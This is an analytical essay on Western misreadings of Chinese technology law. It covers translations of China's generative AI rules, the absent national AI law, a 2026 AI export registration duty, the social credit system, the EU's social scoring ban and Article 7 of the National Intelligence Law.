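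Article 2 of the draft caused a misreading unrelated to its later revision. In DigiChina's English, the draft applied to "the research, development, and use" of generative AI products "and to the provision of services to the public". Toner, one of the four translators, wondered in the forum why regulators would place such duties on researchers when every later article dealt only with providers. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, called a "widely circulated translation" with this wording misleading. They read the Chinese as applying the rules only to those who developed or used generative AI and also offered a service to the public. This reading makes Article 2 consistent with the later articles.

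The final Article 2 has the effect Sun and Zeng described, because it exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. This doesn't prove that they read the draft correctly, since the drafters may have changed their minds. Toner worked from the Chinese, so the English translation probably reflects a reading of the original and did not cause the puzzle. But anyone who had only the English could not have known that another reading existed.

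Some accounts of the final rules make them sound more lenient than they are. Sun and Zeng write that Article 14 "merely" requires providers to stop and remove illegal content and report it. In CLT's text, the article also requires corrections, for example by further training the model. The final rules kept this requirement from the draft but dropped its three-month deadline. Laney Zhang of the Law Library of Congress (2023) correctly reported that the final rules also dropped the fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $13,920), but the draft had reserved that fine for violations that no existing law covered. The final Article 21 still refers other violations to the Cybersecurity Law and similar statutes, which carry their own penalties.

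CLT's final text also has what looks like a translation error. In AGORA's copy, Article 19 requires providers to explain the "sources, models, types" of their training data to inspectors. Sun and Zeng translate this as "source, scale and types", which is almost certainly right. The matching article of the draft has 规模 ("scale"), which shares a character with 模型 ("model"). Readers of CLT's version alone would not learn that inspectors can ask how much data a company used.

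Provisions from the draft still circulate. Longterm Wiki's summary of the final rules includes real-name verification for users, which appears in Article 9 of the draft but not in the final text. The mistake may come from the draft, or from the Cybersecurity Law, which the draft cited as the source of the requirement. In a July 2023 paper, Sheehan counted the draft among China's "three most concrete and impactful regulations" on algorithms and AI. Sheehan clearly labelled it as a draft, but courses still assign the paper, so new students learn about a version that never took effect.

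### The AI law that has not appeared

Sheehan wrote in 2023 that an official draft of a general AI law could appear in late 2023 or 2024. This was a reasonable expectation. In April 2024 the law firm Akin Gump reported that the State Council planned to submit a draft to the legislature that year, but no official draft became public.

English readers could easily mistake the scholars' draft for the missing document. In the introduction to its May 2024 translation, CSET calls the text by Zhang and colleagues "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", which sounds like a government text. The English title includes "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars", as if officials had asked academics to comment, but the Chinese, 学者建议稿, means a draft that scholars are suggesting. CSET does list the professors who wrote it, so a careful reader could work out its status.

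AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) warns that the document "has not been enacted or otherwise finalized". This is true, but it would also be true of a bill before the legislature, which this text never was. There are also competing proposals, including Model Law 2.0 and a draft from Zhejiang University, which the Chinese news outlet Caixin called the "Zhejiang University version" in an October 2026 headline. A provision that appears in only one of these proposals is weak evidence of what the government will adopt.

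Official statements in 2026 differed on AI legislation. In March the head of the legislature's Standing Committee promised more "research" on it, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). In May the State Council's work plan promised to "accelerate comprehensive legislation". In the South China Morning Post article *What do China’s plans for ‘comprehensive’ new AI law mean for future*, Phoebe Zhang took this as the first confirmation that China was drawing up a "comprehensive law". That may be right, but "legislation" can also mean several laws. The legal publisher Chambers thought recent work had moved away from the single law that earlier plans envisaged.

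On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, promised to speed up "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation and separate rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that China still had no national AI law. Nobody had reported an official draft. An agency can promise to research or speed up a law for years without submitting a bill. By November 2026 the legislature had listed AI legislation for review three years in a row.

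Even when a draft is official, it can be hard to find out whether it was adopted. In November 2025 CSET translated a draft data standard but could not find a final text. The authorities may have dropped the draft, still been revising it, or published a final version that CSET didn't find. Until a final text turns up, the translation is evidence only of what the drafters proposed.

### A draft that imposes duties at once

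In October 2026 China published a document that was partly a draft and partly binding. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint announcement by China's commerce and science ministries, proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The public could comment on the draft list until 15 November. But the announcement also required exporters of anything on that list to register before exporting it. This requirement took effect on the day of publication, 16 October, applies even to exports that had already started, and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

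An exporter must register before selling a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, or coming under foreign ownership or control. The form covers the parties, the technology's destination and purpose, and its expected sale price. Drafts usually aren't binding, so a company that assumed they never are would miss this duty. It would also be a mistake to treat the whole announcement as law, because the new bans, including one on exporting AI that generates and mutates malicious code, would start only once the ministries adopted the catalogue. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) was therefore right to call the controls "proposed", but that word doesn't describe the registration requirement.

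The announcement raises the same terminology problem as *bei'an*. The Chinese word for this duty is *dengji* (登记), "registration", and the announcement sets no test for an exporter to pass. On 22 October an account affiliated with Chinese state television reported that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, reported this accurately but then called it China's "new approval for global use of its AI models". "Approval" implies that officials judged the models and decided to let them go abroad. The ministry may have looked closely at the forms, but registration on its own shows only that the companies submitted the information.

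"Approval" would describe the planned system more accurately, because exporters of restricted technologies would need a licence. But Xinhua reported that companies could get automatic licences for open-source releases and for running restricted models on their own cloud servers abroad. The controls would not apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app.

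## Disputes about what Chinese law does in practice

Readers of the same accurate translation can disagree about a rule's effects, because the text doesn't show how often officials enforce the rule, whom they exempt, or what they would do without it. Readers tend to fill these gaps with what they already believe about the Chinese state.

Sheehan thinks international commentary on China's AI rules often makes one of two mistakes. Some commentators dismiss the rules as meaningless because Xi Jinping and the Communist Party can ignore them. Others use the rules as a political prop. Sheehan's example of the second mistake is Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, who in 2023 called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" and warned against letting a rival write the rules for AI.

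### Whom the AI rules bind

The case for dismissing the rules is stronger than Sheehan's brief summary suggests. Cory told the US-China commission that China has the world's most elaborate legal framework for data and the least constrained state access to it. Companies must classify data, protect it and get approval to move it. But no independent court can review the state's access, and nobody has to disclose that access.

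The CAC is formally listed under the Party's Central Committee, and Xi chairs the commission above it, which has never publicly reported a meeting. Cory concludes that outsiders can't reliably tell whether a CAC decision reflects regulatory policy, a party instruction or both. Sheehan accepts part of this, agreeing that Xi dictates policy when he takes a strong interest, as when he cancelled the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised the government.

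Although the rules don't bind the Party, they can still bind companies. Cory's complaint that "the obligations run one way" makes sense only if companies have to obey. He cites the fashion house Dior, which Chinese authorities penalised in September 2025 for sending personal information to its French parent company without approval. Sheehan reports that some companies have had to make more than five filings for a single app, each covering a different algorithm.

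Sheehan also argues that Xi doesn't seem to have micromanaged the AI rules. State media often credit Xi with directing a policy but hadn't done so for these rules, and many provisions can be traced to academics or think tanks. The research tracing the provisions is good evidence for this view, but the lack of credit in state media is weaker evidence in a system as closed as the one Cory describes. That observation also dates from 2023. Xi addressed a Politburo session on AI in April 2025, so he may take a closer interest now.

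Schumer's warning implied that China was regulating AI to set the world's rules. Sheehan thinks global leadership was only a "nice-to-have" for Chinese regulators. They began with recommendation algorithms, which get little attention in international debates about AI governance, and their regulation of these algorithms never uses the term "artificial intelligence". Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act, and China regulated first only because the Act was slow.

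This is good evidence about China's motives, but the rules could spread whatever the motives are. Sheehan expects them to reach other countries through the default settings of Chinese products, such as content controls on language models in Indonesia. Cory has a similar fear, and says the rules could spread through adoption and imitation without any deliberate effort to export an ideology. Schumer was probably wrong about China's motives, but his worry that the rules would spread is harder to dismiss.

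### Social credit

China's social credit system is a good test of Western readings because researchers have had years to compare the popular belief with the documents. In October 2018, US Vice President Mike Pence called it "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". Western journalists compared it to *Black Mirror* and *Minority Report*, according to China Law & Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (2018). Rogier Creemers, a co-founder of DigiChina, called the reality "far more prosaic" than the popular version, which he described as a computer that takes in data about every part of a person's life and produces a score that decides what they may do.

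In *Social credit overview*, a 2018 podcast for CLT, Daum divided the social credit system into three parts. The first is financial credit reporting, which the government wanted to extend to people who had never borrowed from a bank. The second is a set of blacklists for people and companies that break particular laws or legal obligations. The third is a campaign to teach honesty, which includes the points schemes that a few dozen cities have tried. In the 2019 essay *Untrustworthy*, Daum added that neither the 2014 plan that launched the system nor any other high-level document mentions a social credit score. The essay's notes link to CLT's translations of the plan and the blacklist guidelines, so readers can check this.

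The blacklists have the most serious consequences. Each regulator decides which violations put someone on its list, and other agencies then add their own restrictions under written agreements. A company blacklisted for selling tainted food may therefore have trouble getting permission to run a securities business. Daum counted 37 of these agreements in 2018. The courts keep the best-known list, which names people who can obey a judgment but refuse. The bans on buying plane tickets come almost entirely from this list, which is often mistaken for the whole system.

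Much of the confusion about a social credit score came from private companies. In 2015 the central bank allowed eight of them to prepare for credit-reporting licences, including Sesame Credit, an Alibaba affiliate that took customers' purchases into account. Many reporters assumed that Sesame Credit was a trial run for a government score, but none of the eight qualified for a licence. Horsley, in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, adds that the Chinese term for credit reporting is often translated as "credit scoring". Better translation would have prevented that mistake, but even a reader with a perfect translation of the 2014 plan could have believed that Sesame Credit was part of it.

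The system also focuses more on companies than popular accounts suggest. In Asia Society's *The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!*, Daum and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium explain that the legislation focuses on corporations and mostly pools records agencies already had, such as permits and penalties. They found no sign that agencies were adding surveillance data, and the laws specify ordinary spreadsheets rather than sophisticated databases.

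Horsley and Daum are colleagues at Yale, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. But the German think tank MERICS also concluded, in *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, that an all-encompassing score was never part of the plan.

The local schemes are the best evidence against Daum's account. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford research brief, describes city governments that collect data on behaviour and combine rewards with punishments. MERICS found that some pilots used points to steer behaviour beyond what the law required, although by 2022 the authorities had ended those pilots or limited them to volunteers. Daum had said that the city schemes never punished anyone for something that wasn't already a violation. Both could be right if the cities encouraged this extra good behaviour only with rewards, but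 "never" is hard to establish across dozens of local schemes.

*From Datafication to Data State* describes the social credit system's goal as evaluating and intervening in every aspect of citizens' and businesses' lives that matters to the state. The 2014 plan does cover government, commerce, social organisations and the courts, but that breadth isn't evidence that the system uses a single score.

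Daum and Horsley both see harm in the real system. Daum objects that the courts' list treats someone who won't make a formal apology like a company that won't compensate the children it poisoned. Joint enforcement also lets agencies add to the punishments the law already provides. If the underlying law is unjust, as with limits on speech or religion, blacklisting makes the injustice worse. Horsley found that people don't always learn they are on a list or get a chance to challenge it. One university wrongly refused a student a place because the student's father hadn't repaid a bank loan. China had not enacted a national social credit law by January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*, so the standards remained spread across many lower-ranking documents.

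### The EU's ban on social scoring

The EU's AI Act bans some forms of social scoring. Genicot's *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* calls the ban "explicitly inspired by China", but the Act never mentions China. In June 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI recommended a ban on mass-scale scoring of citizens. Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) described the target as "Chinese-style Citizen Scores", but the reporter added "Chinese-style".

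The wording of the Commission's 2021 draft is better evidence, because it would have banned scoring by or for public authorities that rated people's "trustworthiness", which closely matches the popular picture of China. Other EU bodies named China. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises on EU legislation, cited Chinese practice as a worrying example in its comments on the draft, although its public summary, EESC's *AI in Europe*, opens simply with a call for an all-out ban. A study for the European Parliament also mentioned a Chinese social credit score in its discussion of mass surveillance.

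According to Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, while the draft was still under debate, some critics thought the ban might be aimed at a "phantom", while others thought it didn't go far enough.

The final EU AI Act of 2024 drops the references to public authorities and trustworthiness, so its ban on social scoring also covers private companies. It prohibits scores that lead to bad treatment in an unrelated context or out of proportion to the behaviour. The part about unrelated contexts is closer to the system Daum described, in which a food-safety violation can affect a securities licence, than to the popular account of social credit. But the Chinese blacklists involve little automation, so a ban on AI systems would mostly not apply to them.

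The belief that China gives each citizen a score very probably influenced the draft EU AI Act's ban on social scoring and helped win support for it, but neither the draft nor the final Act gives that belief as the reason. The ban may still be useful, since European governments score welfare claimants and European lenders score borrowers. China joined a UN pledge that includes language against social scoring. Germany and Italy had proposed that language with China in mind, but the Chinese government presumably didn't think it described its own system.

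### Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law". Critics of Chinese services abroad, such as TikTok, argue that this means Chinese companies can't refuse to help the intelligence services, so the data they hold on foreign users is exposed. The same argument applies to any Chinese chatbot that stores what foreign users type.

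**The law requires cooperation.** Less than a month after the law passed, Tanner argued in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) that it moved people's duties "from defense to offense", from guarding against foreign spies to helping China's own. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC 2023) warned that Chinese security laws may compel Chinese employees of American companies in China to assist intelligence work. Cory calls Article 7 a "standing cooperation obligation".

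Others go well beyond the text. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article, says the Party announced in Article 7 that it would compel citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world. A Canadian MP, whose remarks appear on openparliament.ca, quoted Article 7 almost exactly, including the words "in accordance with [the] law". But the MP also told a witness that the law compels all Chinese nationals, at home and abroad, to collaborate with state agents on request.

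Daum disputed this reading in an article on CLT in February 2024. He doubted that Article 7 was meant to make people actively gather information or hand it over. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and the law's penalties apply only to people who obstruct intelligence work. The words "in accordance with law" may also subject it to limits in other statutes, such as the personal information protection law. The law doesn't define "intelligence", but Article 11 describes the information to be collected as concerning foreign-linked conduct that endangers China's security or interests.

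These limits may protect companies less than they seem to. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* points to two other articles. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request "necessary support, assistance, and cooperation", and Article 16 lets their officers question people and read or collect relevant files. An agency could plausibly treat a flat refusal as obstruction. The word "interests" is also very broad.

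Lawyers disagree about whether China's intelligence law applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese law firm told Huawei in 2018 that the law didn't apply to its foreign subsidiaries or their employees. The Swedish firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded in 2019 that it could, but said the firm had read an English version literally, without interpreting the law within the Chinese legal system. Carlsson (2025) argues in *Kinas underrättelselag* that the law reaches whole corporate groups, because a Chinese parent can instruct its subsidiaries. The brief, from Sweden's national China centre, links to CLT's translation.

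Daum largely agrees with the critics that companies can't refuse government requests, but for a different reason. He thinks a company would struggle to resist a direct request from the police or security services whatever Article 7 says. Carlsson likewise traces the duty to power and custom rather than to any statute, and concludes that the law made no practical difference to Chinese citizens. *TikTok* (2024), a report from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), attributes the risk to both "legal and extra-legal" power to compel companies. Cory emphasises the lack of independent courts, which would leave companies exposed even under a much narrower law.

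What other governments should do depends on where the danger comes from. An amendment or a good legal opinion might remove a danger that came from Article 7, but neither would do much about one that comes from the state's power over people and property in China. Carlsson adds that the state can pressure people abroad, including those who aren't Chinese citizens, through their relatives or assets in China. Daum's reading therefore gives people who are worried about a Chinese app little reason to worry less.

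**Foreign users' data is exposed.** "Exposed" can mean that Chinese intelligence could get the data or that it already has. Cory argues that it could, because the power to compel companies is "always on" whether or not anyone uses it. He concedes that public evidence can't settle whether China's digital expansion abroad is deliberately aimed at collecting foreign data. The danger for a particular service also depends on what data it stores and whether staff in China can access it, neither of which can be determined from Article 7.

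Daum disagrees with the critics mainly about what the law requires. He doesn't defend Chinese security policy. In Hong Kong Free Press' *China's sweeping new anti-espionage law comes into effect* (2023), he described a "whole-of-society approach" to anything that threatens a very broad idea of national security.

The law may also have mattered more as an announcement than as a new power. Rao (2025), in *Signaling Through National Security Lawmaking*, asks why China turned to legislation for national security at all. Whatever the Party intended, foreign governments and companies responded to Article 7 by scrutinising Chinese citizens and businesses, according to the Cipher Brief article. If Daum and Carlsson are right, Chinese companies lost foreign trust over a duty their government could enforce before the law passed.

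### Whether the West lacks translations or expertise

In *Lost in translation*, Messingschlager argues that Western governments have plenty of Mandarin speakers and translation software but still misread China because they lack independent expertise. He defines competence as data and language, and expertise as context and judgement. For example, a competent analyst notices that local government debt is rising, while an expert also remembers how similar pressures disrupted reforms in 1988 and can judge whether the current problem is cyclical or a threat to the regime.

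The dispute over the intelligence law supports Messingschlager, because a reader can't learn from the English text of Article 7 how a Chinese company would respond to a security officer. His own main example is less convincing. He says Western commentators misread Xi's 2021 "common prosperity" campaign as a return to Maoism, although Chinese officials had stressed that it meant neither egalitarianism nor "robbing the rich". Anyone could translate those public assurances. Judging whether to believe them would require expertise, but Messingschlager mostly takes them at face value.

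Social credit is a harder case for Messingschlager. Daum and Horsley were explaining the system in English, for free, in 2018. The EU's draft appeared more than two years later, and Genicot's article still describes the Chinese plan as aiming to rate every citizen. The expertise was available, but many people either didn't come across it or didn't believe it. Messingschlager's remarks that officials work to short deadlines and can harm their careers by disagreeing with colleagues explain this better than a shortage of experts does. His proposal for quarterly sessions in which outside scholars challenge government analysts would address that directly.

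The commentary from CLT and DigiChina also has gaps. Daum's article on the intelligence law came more than six years after Tanner's, when the other reading was already well established. DigiChina took its English version of a related statute, the *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), from Creemers's blog and warned that it had not edited or double-checked the text.

When expert commentary reaches officials, it can support the more pessimistic side. Cory drew on Horsley's DigiChina analysis of the CAC's party status and Creemers's account of its power to argue that nothing effectively limits the state's access to data, although both scholars had rejected the myth of the citizen score. Better expertise also wouldn't settle every dispute, since Tanner, Daum and Carlsson all know the subject and still read the intelligence law differently. To judge the risk to foreign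 users, they would need to know how often Chinese intelligence officers ask companies for those users' data and what happens when a company refuses, but China doesn't publish that information.
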